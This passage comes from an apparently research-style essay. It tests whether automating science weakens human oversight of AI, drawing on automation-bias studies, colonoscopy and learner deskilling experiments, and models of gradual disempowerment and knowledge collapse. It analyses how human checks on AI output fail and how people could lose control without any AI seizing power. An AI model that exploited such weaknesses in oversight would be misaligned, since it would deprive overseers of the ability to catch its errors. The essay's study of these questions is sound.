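| Cancers found, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. Cancers that appear between screenings, the best available sign of what the readers missed, did not become more common. The trial didn't measure whether fewer women will die or whether some of the extra cancers would never have caused harm, so neither is known yet. But it was large, randomised and run in ordinary practice, so it is much stronger evidence than the mammography experiment with 27 readers.

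Premise 2 concerns how well people catch the machine's own failures. MASAI doesn't refute it, because the number of the AI's misses that radiologists caught can't be determined from the trial's totals. They may have caught fewer than an unaided reader would have, while the AI made up for it elsewhere. MASAI would refute a broader premise that adding automation makes the overall result worse.

That is what happened in Skitka's experiment, where the students with the aid did better overall. Her averages show where the gains and losses came from:

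| Correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| The 88 events where the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| The 12 events where it was wrong | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Users gained about 11 correct responses from the aid and lost about six because of it. If each of the 12 events had mattered twice as much as an ordinary one, the aid would have done more harm than good.

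In breast screening, a missed cancer is equally bad whoever missed it, so the total is the right measure. Oversight of AI research may be more like the case where the 12 events matter more. An AI system might prevent a thousand coding slips but let through one flaw in a training method that affects every later model, and a company that only counted errors would record this as a large improvement.

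Checking everything would defeat much of the purpose of automation. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a system performed worse with a computer's help, because the operator still made all the decisions and also had to check the computer. The MASAI trial avoided this by using AI to select which mammograms needed a second reader. Research laboratories could focus their reviewers' attention similarly, but they would need a good measure of risk. The trial's software could learn from many past mammograms with known outcomes, but few kinds of research have such a record.

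### Making people answer for their checks

Holding people responsible for mistakes is a common way to try to make them check more carefully, but the evidence that it works is mixed. In a study from the 1990s, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights on which the automation sometimes failed. Making some pilots more accountable for their performance than others had no significant effect.

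Mosier and colleagues did find that pilots who said they felt responsible for their performance, and for how they used the automation, were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, also found less automation bias among people who saw themselves as accountable. Both findings are correlations, and Mosier and colleagues looked for this pattern among the pilots after seeing their main result. A conscientious pilot may both feel responsible and check the instruments, without either causing the other.

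So we shouldn't expect much from a rule that a named scientist must sign every AI-generated paper. The scientist may sign without reading it any more carefully than before. Asking them whether they checked it wouldn't settle the matter, because some of the pilots, when they explained their decisions afterwards, "remembered" seeing confirming signals that had never appeared.

### How far cockpits and clinics resemble science

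Scientists usually have much more time than pilots to check automated work. A malfunction in the flight simulator lasted ten seconds, while a chemist who is unsure about an agent's report can return to it the next day. Extra time should help. The programmers who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it, although some of the difference must be time spent on the repair.

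But people have to spend the extra time on checking. A laboratory head with fifty agents, three grant applications and a class to teach is like the people in the simulator who had to steer and manage fuel while automation seemed to be handling the gauges. A reviewer whose only job is to find the flaw in one report is more like the people who only watched the gauges and caught the failures very efficiently. Complacency in science may therefore depend heavily on how institutions organise the work.

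In other ways, checking is harder in science. Skitka's students could compare the aid's instructions with gauges that were always right. A biologist who doubts an agent's claim about a gene may need months of experiments to check it. The experimenters also planted far more errors than a good AI system is likely to make. The aid was wrong on 12 events in 100, and the simulator's computer missed at least two malfunctions in every 16. If an agent makes one serious mistake in a thousand experiments, its supervisor will have much less reason to expect one on any given day.

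Feedback is also slower in science. The programmers learned of their mistakes within the session, and a screening programme finds out about many missed cancers before the next round. An error in a scientific paper may surface years later or never. Without feedback, reviewers can't find out that they have become careless.

Many people may look at an important scientific result, including rivals who want to find a mistake, whereas a participant alone in a simulator had nobody like that. This is only a partial remedy. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and a result that few people care about may have only one reader.

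There is little direct evidence from science. The closest is Bodkin and colleagues' finding that the number of review comments fell, but this can't show whether reviewers missed more errors. Nobody seems to have measured how often working scientists catch planted mistakes in an AI agent's research, or whether they catch fewer after a year of good results. A large laboratory could test this by planting the same kinds of flaw in reports from agents and from junior colleagues. If its scientists caught fewer in the agents' reports, and the difference grew as they got used to the agents, premise 2 would have support from science as well as from aviation and medicine.

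## Whether research skills fade or fail to form when AI does the work

Premise 3 is that people build and keep the skill that oversight needs by doing research. When a machine takes over that work, people who have the skill can lose it, which is called deskilling. Learners can also fail to form the skill at all, because the machine does the work they would have practiced on. A researcher who has spent ten years working out why experiments fail may get worse at it once agents do it for her, but she can still try to get back into practice. A student who joins her laboratory next year may never learn to do it, and may not know that anything is missing.

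### Endoscopists with and without AI

Arguments about deskilling by AI usually start with colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality. AI systems can now mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera passes them.

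Four Polish centres began using such a system routinely in late 2021. They then chose at random which colonoscopies to do with AI, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. This let Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compare the unaided work of 19 doctors, each with more than 2,000 colonoscopies behind them, in the three months before and after the system arrived. Sánchez reports that the doctors found an adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

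Random assignment only decided which of the later patients got AI, so it doesn't rule out other explanations for the difference in detection between earlier and later patients. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after AI arrived, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. He also doubts that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists further published objections: the earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect detection, nobody reported how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, and neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell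 significantly.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Six had done more than 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other seven had done between 100 and 1,000.

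| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Unaided colonoscopies, before and after | 795 and 648 | 1,753 and 1,521 |
| AI in the final period | Still in use on other patients | Withdrawn |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Unaided finds, experienced doctors | 28.4%, then 22.4% | 28.3%, then 27.2% |
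| Unaided finds, less experienced doctors | Not studied | 31.9%, then 36.3% |

Neither change in Norway was statistically significant. The apparent gain among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each examination, because the doctors who found the most had done more of the later examinations.

Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were switching between examinations with AI and without it, and may have got used to waiting for the machine to mark something. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that such an effect could wear off after AI is withdrawn, which would make it a change of habit more than a loss of skill. The measures also differ. The Norwegian one excludes polyps under 5 mm, so it would miss a decline limited to the smallest growths. The Polish doctors' decline may have been of this kind, since their detection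 of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have had little reason to depend on the system. They made finds in 26.7% of examinations with AI, slightly fewer than without it. Pedersen and colleagues wonder whether these doctors were less keen on the tool and so used it less effectively. Because AI didn't help these doctors, the trial is a weak test of whether experts lose skill when they rely on it.

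The Norwegian trial was also too small to rule out a modest loss. Its designers chose a sample size likely to detect a change of five percentage points. For the experienced doctors, the odds of a find (the chance of making one divided by the chance of not making one) were 0.93 times as high after AI as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The comparison is rough because the two studies counted different things, but a true ratio of 0.85 lies within both intervals. At that ratio, a doctor who used to find something in 28% of patients would find something in 25%.

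Neither study followed a comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so neither could separate the effect of AI from that of time. This matters most for the less experienced Norwegians, whose final phase came well over a year after their first. They should have improved with practice, and that improvement could hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues make the same criticism of a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection held steady after AI was introduced.

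In reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and colleagues called it hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. Yuichi Mori of the University of Oslo worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, so the disagreement isn't between rival research groups. On present evidence, expert endoscopists who use AI may become somewhat worse at working without it, but nobody has shown that the decline lasts.

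### Skills that people stop using for years

Three months is a short time to forget a skill, but there is some evidence about longer periods. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used non-AI automated software for more than a decade. When the accountants lost the software, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. This is a clearer case of deskilling than the Polish study, because a busy schedule would not easily explain forgetting a procedure. However, the study covers only one group of accountants, and a forgotten routine may be fairly easy to relearn from a manual.

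Pilots provide a better guide to which skills fade. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots of automated aircraft largely kept their manual flying skills but had become worse at keeping track of the situation, diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. In their reply to the letters, however, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which heavy use of automation weakened manual skills.

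If Casner and colleagues are right, the skills that fade fastest are the ones most needed for oversight. Pilots may still be able to land a plane by hand, but supervising AI research is more like working out why three instruments disagree. Such problems are rare when the automation works well, so supervisors get little practice at them.

The Polish result can also be read as a shift in attention, which van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call "skill reallocation" in a letter with the same title as the study it discusses, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor who trusts the AI to spot polyps might spend less effort scanning each image and more on making sure the camera sees every fold of the bowel. They argue that this is harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need when the AI is unavailable or wrong.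 That standard is sensible, but the Polish study didn't measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

### Learners who have AI at hand

The experiments on learners provide better evidence because researchers can randomly assign people to work with or without AI. Lenharo reports one in which Shen and Tamkin, two researchers at Anthropic, gave 52 software engineers a basic programming task using a library (a collection of ready-made code) that was new to them. All the engineers could search the web and read instructions, and the researchers also prompted half of them to use an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the engineers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The AI group did especially badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code.

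None of these engineers had lost a skill. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) explains that scoring lower than people who practised without AI is not the same as getting worse. An engineer who scored 50% may have known much more about the library than she did that morning. She failed to form skill in the sense that she learned less than she could have.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three larger experiments. In the first, 354 people recruited online worked on 15 fraction problems. For the first 12, some had an AI assistant that would give them the answer if they asked. The assistant then disappeared without warning. On the last three, this group got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout.

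Part of this gap came from a flaw Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass that test by copying its answers, even if they couldn't do fractions. More than a quarter of the people working alone dropped out of the analysis, compared with about 3% of those with AI, so the AI group probably kept more people who were bad at fractions. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on a test given before the AI appeared. Among the 585 people analyzed, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, found 76% against 89%.

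The people without AI had more practice, because they had just worked through a dozen problems themselves, and the people with AI may have lost the will to try. The people with AI wouldn't have forgotten fractions in a quarter of an hour. Liu and colleagues recorded how often people skipped a problem, which didn't affect their pay. People who had used AI skipped more, although in the second experiment the difference could have been due to chance. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would explain only about half of the gap between the groups in each experiment. The test came immediately after people lost access to the AI, so it can't show whether either effect lasted until the next day.

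How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked it for answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints or explanations got 76%, almost the same as people who had never had AI. The groups had done about equally well on the first test, but people chose how to use the AI, and those who asked for hints may have been people who would learn more anyway.

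In 2025, Bastani and colleagues assigned high-school students to different versions of an AI assistant. Students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did better on their mathematics practice problems but worse than other students once they had to work alone. A version designed as a tutor, which gave hints, largely avoided this harm.

Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, looked more closely at what people do before they ask for help. In their experiment, 124 people solved puzzles by using five clues to put six objects in order. Everyone first worked alone. Then, for 20 minutes, some could ask a simulated AI to reveal where one of the objects went, for a small or slightly larger point deduction. Finally, everyone worked alone again.

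All the groups were about equally accurate at the end, but people for whom help had been cheap were slower, averaging 112 seconds per puzzle compared with 92 seconds for people who had never had AI. Once Wu and colleagues allowed for people's ability at the start, how often they had asked for help did not predict how much they improved. How long they had thought before asking did, but only weakly. So someone who struggles with a puzzle and then asks for three hints may learn more than someone who asks for one immediately.

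Some experiments have found no harm. Trattner cites one by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people make better decisions while they had it. They were no worse without it afterwards, though they hadn't learned anything from it either. In another, by Buçinca and colleagues, people who received explanations that contrasted one option with another did better alone afterwards than people who received ordinary explanations. Professional Go players, who have to play without a computer, improved after superhuman programs appeared. AI is more likely to get in the way of learning when it gives answers to people who have no reason to work out anything for themselves.

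In the longest study that Trattner cites, Strömberg and colleagues followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students over 30 months. They estimated that students who took up AI got higher homework marks but lower marks in exams they sat without it. Students adopted AI at different times and for their own reasons, so the estimate depends on assumptions about how they would otherwise have done. But the result resembles what Bastani and colleagues found over a much shorter period, and it suggests that students don't quickly learn to avoid the problem.

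### Whether research taste depends on practice

None of these experiments measured research judgement. Knowing a programming library or adding fractions is very different from sensing that a result is too good to be true, which scientists usually take years to learn. A direct test would randomly assign doctoral students to work with or without AI for five years, then compare how well they chose problems and spotted bad results. Few students would agree to be assigned at random, and the AI would be five years out of date by the end.

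The evidence so far is mainly testimony. In October 2026 the Chinese newspaper Guangming Daily asked scientists whether AI would weaken people's ability to do research. Miao Dongjing, who works on precision measurement, thinks people will lose their sense of where an error might be before they lose the ability to correct it. Correcting an error can follow a standard procedure, whereas suspecting one takes intuition built up over a long time. Luo Tao, who studies concrete for dams, says many of his students now ask a model for a topic, and most of the "innovations" it suggests are recombinations of existing work. His own best questions have come from things like an unexpected crack he saw on site.

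Chen Xiaole, who looks for useful peptides (short chains of amino acids) in natural products, disagrees. He used to spend weeks or months separating and purifying samples. AI can now predict early which components are worth the effort, and he thinks this leaves researchers more time for work that needs scientific insight. But Chen learned to judge peptides during the years he purified them by hand. His experience shows that a trained scientist can stop doing this work without feeling worse off, but it doesn't show that a new student could skip it.

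There is good reason to doubt that taste requires hands-on work. AI models have learned to predict which of two research ideas will do better by training on records of past results, without running any experiments. If a model can acquire predictive taste from feedback alone, perhaps a person can too. A student could practice without doing research by reading descriptions of 500 old experiments, guessing how each turned out, and looking up the answer. That would give her more feedback in a month than most students get in a doctorate.

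The comparison with models is limited, because the models learned a narrow kind of forecasting from thousands of examples, and few students have the patience for that. Written records also leave out most of what goes wrong in a laboratory. Researchers rarely report in a paper that readings drifted because someone had left a window open, but a researcher who has seen this happen will think of the window next time. It seems likely that people can learn to forecast results partly from records but learn to suspect results mainly by producing some bad ones.

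Using AI can also change which ideas a researcher notices. A young mathematician gets stuck less often thanks to AI, but admitted missing a few obvious observations because it hadn't suggested them: "If you're given 5 ideas, it's hard to keep looking for a 6th".

### The next generation of mathematicians

That remark comes from *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), which reports survey answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. Asked whether they had become more or less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months, 69.9% said less likely.

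The figure is striking but easy to read too much into. The question didn't measure how much less likely people were to stay, so someone who went from 95% sure of staying to 90% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. It also didn't mention AI, although almost all the rest of the survey was about it. Brandenberger and colleagues distributed the survey through departmental mailing lists and word of mouth, and they warn that it isn't a rigorous scientific study. Worried people may have been more likely to answer. On the other hand, almost everyone answered before OpenAI released its hundreds of results on 6 October, and that release is unlikely to have reassured them.

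The written answers are more informative about how skill might fail to form. Several respondents described the temptation to use AI to avoid struggling with an argument. One now spends less time working through arguments in papers and sometimes asks AI for a step-by-step explanation instead, but finds that each shortcut makes the struggle harder the next time: "I genuinely feel this is making me stupider". Another compared an AI-generated proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. The respondent could walk across it and be sure every plank was solid, but had never touched the rock in the valley below and couldn't see why the bridge had to be there.

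Students who want to learn without relying on AI may be at a disadvantage. One respondent avoids AI in order to develop as a mathematician, but sees other students use it and publish more, which may make them more attractive to employers. Another's supervisor expects heavy use of AI. These students already understand the risk to their skills, so warning them would achieve little.

AI may also remove the easy problems on which people learn. Students need problems that are hard enough to teach them something but easy enough to finish, and AI can already solve many of these. One respondent's first paper came about because an older student needed someone to do simple but tedious calculations. That work led to a mentor and a research project, but AI could now do the calculations easily. Other respondents were afraid to start on any well-known problem in case someone solved it with a single prompt.

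Some respondents were less gloomy. One expected mathematics to attract "a different crowd", who might enjoy its social side more. Another said AI had sped up their work and let them think more about how the pieces of an argument fit together, though they expected AI to overtake them at that too. The survey also can't show that people who leave would no longer contribute to oversight, since one was considering a move into AI safety.

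If many of them do leave, or stay without learning to work unaided, the effect will be slow to appear. Most of today's experts will still be working in ten years, so an organisation that judges its capacity for oversight by its senior staff will notice nothing wrong. By the time those people retire, their replacements will have trained entirely alongside AI. Training more experts would then take years, with fewer people left to teach them.

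### What calculators replaced

One objection is that people have had the same worry about every new tool and have usually been wrong. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that students who used calculators became better at both calculation and problem-solving. Few people can work out a square root by hand, and this has not harmed science. Perhaps researchers who no longer write code or prove lemmas will become better at something more useful.

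This serious objection should make us suspicious of any argument that treats every lost skill as a loss to science. But the record of earlier tools is mixed. Margondai and colleagues also mention a study in which people who relied heavily on satellite navigation had worse spatial memory, which then declined more steeply over three years. Many of the classroom studies tested calculators alongside ordinary arithmetic lessons, so they show that calculators can help students who still learn arithmetic, but they don't show that students can do without learning it.

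Margondai and colleagues also suggest that AI may differ from earlier tools because it takes over the composition of thought as well as storage and calculation, although they regard this as a hypothesis with only early and limited support. Someone using a calculator still decides what to add up and why, but an agent that designs an experiment, runs it and explains the result leaves its user much less to decide.

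A calculator is also easy to oversee. Someone who multiplies 19 by 21 and sees 3,990 will realise that she has pressed a wrong key, because she knows the answer should be about 400. She needs a rough sense of size to notice this, but she doesn't need long multiplication. So it is useful to ask whether scientists need a given research skill to notice an AI's mistakes, as she needs that sense of size, or can do so without it, as she can without long multiplication.

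Much of what AI has taken over is probably as safe to forget as long multiplication. A supervisor of AI research can manage without remembering the exact commands of a programming language, formatting references or carrying out a routine derivation. She would do the job worse without the ability to guess roughly what an experiment should show, think of what else could have produced the result, and keep looking for a fault after the easy explanations have run out. The studies of learners and pilots give some reason to worry about these three abilities in particular. The engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study did worst at diagnosing errors, the pilots in Casner's got worse at diagnosing failures, and the participants in Liu and colleagues' gave up sooner.

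New skills could make up for the loss if working with AI taught people to catch its mistakes, but so far there is little sign that experience alone does this. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, programmers who had more experience with AI agents were no better at fixing hidden defects, but the group improved once the researchers showed them what they had missed. So premise 3 is too strong if it means that people can learn to oversee AI only by doing research. To learn this, they need to make their own judgements and find out when they were wrong, which they have usually done through research.

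## Competition, incentives and gradual disempowerment

Premise 4 is that competition stops companies and other institutions from correcting the loss of research skills. It comes from a larger argument about how people could lose influence over society even if no AI system tried to seize power.

### Institutions that need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that institutions serve people fairly well partly because they depend on those people. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumers, who mostly earn their money by working, account for about 70% of spending. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens educated and productive. Governments funded by oil revenue depend on their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. Harmful ideologies have also had limits, because those that ruined the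 communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities.

People also steer institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting. Kulveit and colleagues think that institutions' dependence on people may matter more, at least for states, and that people overlook this dependence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

AI could end this dependence. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks and people moved into more complex ones, but AI may be able to do those as well. Competition then rewards whoever replaces people first. A company that insists on human approval for every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and may lose customers to it. A state that relies on human officials and soldiers may fall behind one that relies on AI. Employers also pay payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but not for software.

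The expectation that AI will take over a task can do damage before AI does so, because companies stop training staff for the task and students stop learning it. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment." For premise 4, this means a field could stop producing experts while AI still depends on them.

The argument's final step is meant to explain why one institution wouldn't correct the problems caused by another. A state could regulate companies that replace people, but those companies can use their profits to lobby the state. The state could also tax AI companies and give the money to people who have lost their wages, but those people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on their taxes. People might end up rich but with little say in anything. In the worst case, they might be unable to compete with AI for land, energy and food.

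The argument for gradual disempowerment rests on incentives and historical analogy, and nobody has measured how much of people's influence comes from being useful. Oil states are the closest thing to a test, and they don't all behave alike. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can outlast some of the conditions that helped create them.

### Scientists' power to refuse

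Kulveit and colleagues say a similar argument could apply to research, but they don't develop it. It would begin with the fact that funders, companies and states have wanted things like medicines, weapons and new products, and could get them only from scientists. Scientists were scarce, so they could ask for something in return. Companies let them publish, and universities let them choose their own topics.

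Scientists could also refuse to work on a project. Kulveit and colleagues make this point about soldiers and police, who limit what a government can do because they may disobey. One scientist's refusal rarely stops a project. When the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in 1944, it went on without him. But biologists worried about recombinant DNA paused some of their own experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference in 1975. Tomašev and colleagues cite Asilomar as a precedent for scientists regulating themselves. The pause could work because nobody could do the experiments without biologists.

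Suppose a drug company would lose $2 million if its chief chemist resigned, because replacing her would take a year. If she threatens to leave unless the company runs an extra safety test for $500,000, it will probably run the test. But if an AI system could take over her work immediately for $20,000, the company could let her leave. She can still refuse to work without the test, but refusing no longer changes what research happens, so she has lost her agency over it.

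Scientists haven't always used their power to refuse well, and most of Joseph Rotblat's colleagues stayed on the Manhattan Project when he left. Companies train AI systems to refuse some requests too, but the company decides what its model will refuse, whereas a thousand chemists would each decide for themselves.

### How long a bottleneck lasts

Human work keeps its value as long as it is a bottleneck, meaning a step that research needs and AI can't do. Suppose a project has ten steps and each takes a researcher a month. If AI learns to do nine of them almost instantly, the project takes one month instead of ten. The researcher who does the remaining step can now complete ten projects in the time that one used to take, so her work is worth more than before. Once AI learns to do that step too, her work is no longer a bottleneck and loses its value.

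High pay for experts is poor evidence that their position is secure. Kulveit and colleagues show a simplified model in which wages rise as automation begins, then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

Economists disagree about whether human work will remain a bottleneck. In a 2025 model by Pascual Restrepo, AI eventually does all the work that growth depends on. Total wages don't fall below their earlier level, but they shrink towards zero as a share of the economy, and Restrepo concludes that "we won't be missed". Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reply that people will still be needed to check what AI produces.

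A bottleneck also gives scientists power only if they control it. Tomašev and colleagues argue that as ideas become easier to generate, physical testing and the money to pay for it will limit research. By one estimate they cite, a new drug costs about $2.6 billion to bring to market, and the inflation-adjusted cost has roughly doubled every nine years. Drug trials will need human volunteers for a long time, but volunteers don't choose the research programme. A shortage of telescope time gives power to whoever allocates it, which today is usually a committee of astronomers but could be someone else.

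Law can also create bottlenecks. Patent offices and courts have generally been unwilling to recognise a machine as an inventor, so a company may be unable to patent something that AI discovered almost entirely by itself. A drug company that needs a patent to recover the cost of its trials therefore has a reason to keep a scientist involved, and to exaggerate what the scientist did. Tomašev and colleagues warn that companies might instead keep AI's discoveries as trade secrets, which would leave outside scientists with less to examine.

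### Why each employer trains too few people

Expertise is partly a public good, because an expert's knowledge benefits people who didn't pay for her training. Suppose that training a junior researcher costs her employer 100. The employer gets back 40 in better work. Each of 19 other employers gains 5, because she may later work for them, review their papers or warn them about a faulty method. The total return is

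$$40 + 19 \times 5 = 135$$

so the training is worth more than it costs. But the employer would spend 100 to get 40, so it doesn't train her, and nor does anyone else.

If all 20 employers agreed to train one junior each, each would spend 100 and get back 135, a gain of 35. But an employer that quietly dropped out would spend nothing and still get 95 from the training done by the other 19. Each employer does best by leaving the training to others, so the agreement is hard to maintain.

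This happens even among employers that don't compete. Competition makes it worse, because an employer that trains people has higher costs than its rivals, which can then hire those people.

Employers have trained juniors anyway, partly because juniors did useful routine work while they learned. If that work was worth 70 in the example, the employer got back 110, and training paid for itself. If AI can do the routine work for almost nothing, the 70 disappears. The junior could cover the gap herself by accepting low pay, as many doctoral students do, but this would be unwise if she expected AI to take the job she was training for.

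The problem may be milder in AI research than the example suggests, because a few large companies employ many of the experts. A single company that employed everyone would receive the full 135 and so would have a strong incentive to train juniors. However, the leading AI companies are racing one another, and a junior may take years to become useful.

### Human checking as the scarce input

Catalini and colleagues build this shortage of training into a model of the whole economy. It compares two costs. The cost of getting AI to do a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of having a person check the result depends on human time:

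$$\text{cost of a human check} = \frac{\text{wage} \times \text{time until the outcome is clear}}{\text{checker's experience}}$$

Companies will tend to use AI without proper checks wherever the work is cheap and a check costs more than it is worth to them. Over time, more tasks meet these conditions. If the average checker has half as much experience, each check costs twice as much, and companies will skip more of them.

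Experience itself grows through education and practice and fades with time. In the model, the stock of experience *S* changes at the rate

$$\delta E^{\gamma}P^{1-\gamma} - dS$$

where *E* is time spent in education, *P* is practice, δ measures how efficiently people learn, *d* is the share of experience lost each year, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight given to education. Because education and practice are multiplied together, neither is any use alone. If they have equal weight, cutting practice by three-quarters halves the amount of new experience. If practice stops altogether and 5% of experience fades each year, half of the stock is gone in about 14 years.

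The formula assumes much of premise 3, since it rules out learning from study alone. But practice in the model can include realistic simulations. For example, a student who judges old experiments before learning how they turned out could count as practising.

Catalini and colleagues call this loss of training the "Missing Junior Loop", and they describe a related problem among senior staff, the "Codifier's Curse". An expert who corrects an AI system's mistake gives the system an example to learn from, and so helps to replace herself. Experts as a group might prefer to withhold their corrections, but a company can usually find another expert who will provide them for a fee, so an expert who refuses loses the money without protecting anyone's job.

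Some evidence suggests that companies are hiring fewer beginners. Catalini and colleagues cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and others, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 16% in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. The decline was concentrated where AI replaces work instead of assisting with it. The study covers occupations in general, not research laboratories, and it doesn't show that the remaining workers check AI's output less well.

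The model's weakest point is its treatment of AI checkers. Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors make matters much worse when AI checks AI, but they don't measure how much. If AI checkers are good and independent enough, human checking will stop being scarce, and Restrepo will be right.

### Knowledge that nobody is paid to produce

A second model concerns what people learn from one another. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) divides knowledge into general knowledge and knowledge of a particular case. Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an investor, who needs to know how stocks and bonds work and how much risk she can tolerate. People usually learn both kinds at once. A doctor who works out what is wrong with one patient also learns something about the disease, and some of that reaches other doctors.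 But she does the work to help her patient, and nobody pays her for what other doctors learn from it.

If an AI agent tells a doctor what is wrong with a patient, the patient gets good treatment, but the doctor has less reason to investigate the case herself. Her colleagues then learn less from her, and general medical knowledge also goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. Doctors who know less medicine benefit less from investigating their own cases, so they investigate even less.

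In the model, the stock of general knowledge *X* changes from one generation to the next according to

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + N} + \Sigma^2$$

where *N* is what this generation's efforts add and Σ² is how fast knowledge goes out of date. Suppose that *X* is 4, *N* is 1 and Σ² is 0.05. The next generation also has 4, so knowledge holds steady. If AI halves people's efforts, and therefore *N*, the next generation has about 3.7. The stock goes on falling to about 2.9 even if people cut their efforts no further.

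A complete collapse of general knowledge is a stable outcome only if the elasticity of effort is above 4, which means roughly that people cut their learning by more than a third when the reward for it falls by a tenth. In that case, sufficiently accurate AI advice drives general knowledge to zero. If the elasticity is below 4, knowledge settles at a reduced level, which falls further as the advice improves. An elasticity above 4 seems high for scientists, many of whom would study their subject for very little reward, but *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that Acemoglu and colleagues don't measure the elasticity.

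*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* also questions the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge. This year's mathematics is a clear counterexample to that assumption. Acemoglu and colleagues do allow for AI-made knowledge in an extension of their model, and mention formal proof as a field that can produce it. In that extension, general knowledge never reaches zero, but better AI advice still reduces human effort. Oversight depends on what people themselves know, and millions of lines of Lean that nobody has read add very little to that.

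Another objection, from Robbins in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, is that the model has no overlapping generations. In real science, older researchers teach younger ones for decades, which should slow the loss. But they can't teach what they never learned, and a professor who retired in 2024, for example, has never supervised today's agents.

The model's proposed remedy is highly relevant to premise 4. According to the Stone Center, it is a temporary moratorium on agentic AI while people rebuild their knowledge, followed by a permanent cap on the AI's accuracy. A company that deliberately made its AI's advice worse would lose customers to one that didn't, and *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* judges the cap infeasible in most cases for this sort of reason. MIT Sloan reports that Catalini also doubts that limits confining AI to assisting people would survive competition.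 A more practical result of the model is that wider sharing of what people learn always helps, because each person's effort then teaches more people.

### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios leave out most forces other than competition. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, every feedback makes the loss of human control worse, and people watch it happen without resisting. Jedlička thinks this is unlike history. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The people AI now threatens are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise than the textile workers were.

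Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese government can control how companies deploy AI, so both may respond differently from the United States. The expectation of powerful AI may even set off a social upheaval before such AI exists, which would then change how it develops or whether it develops at all. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

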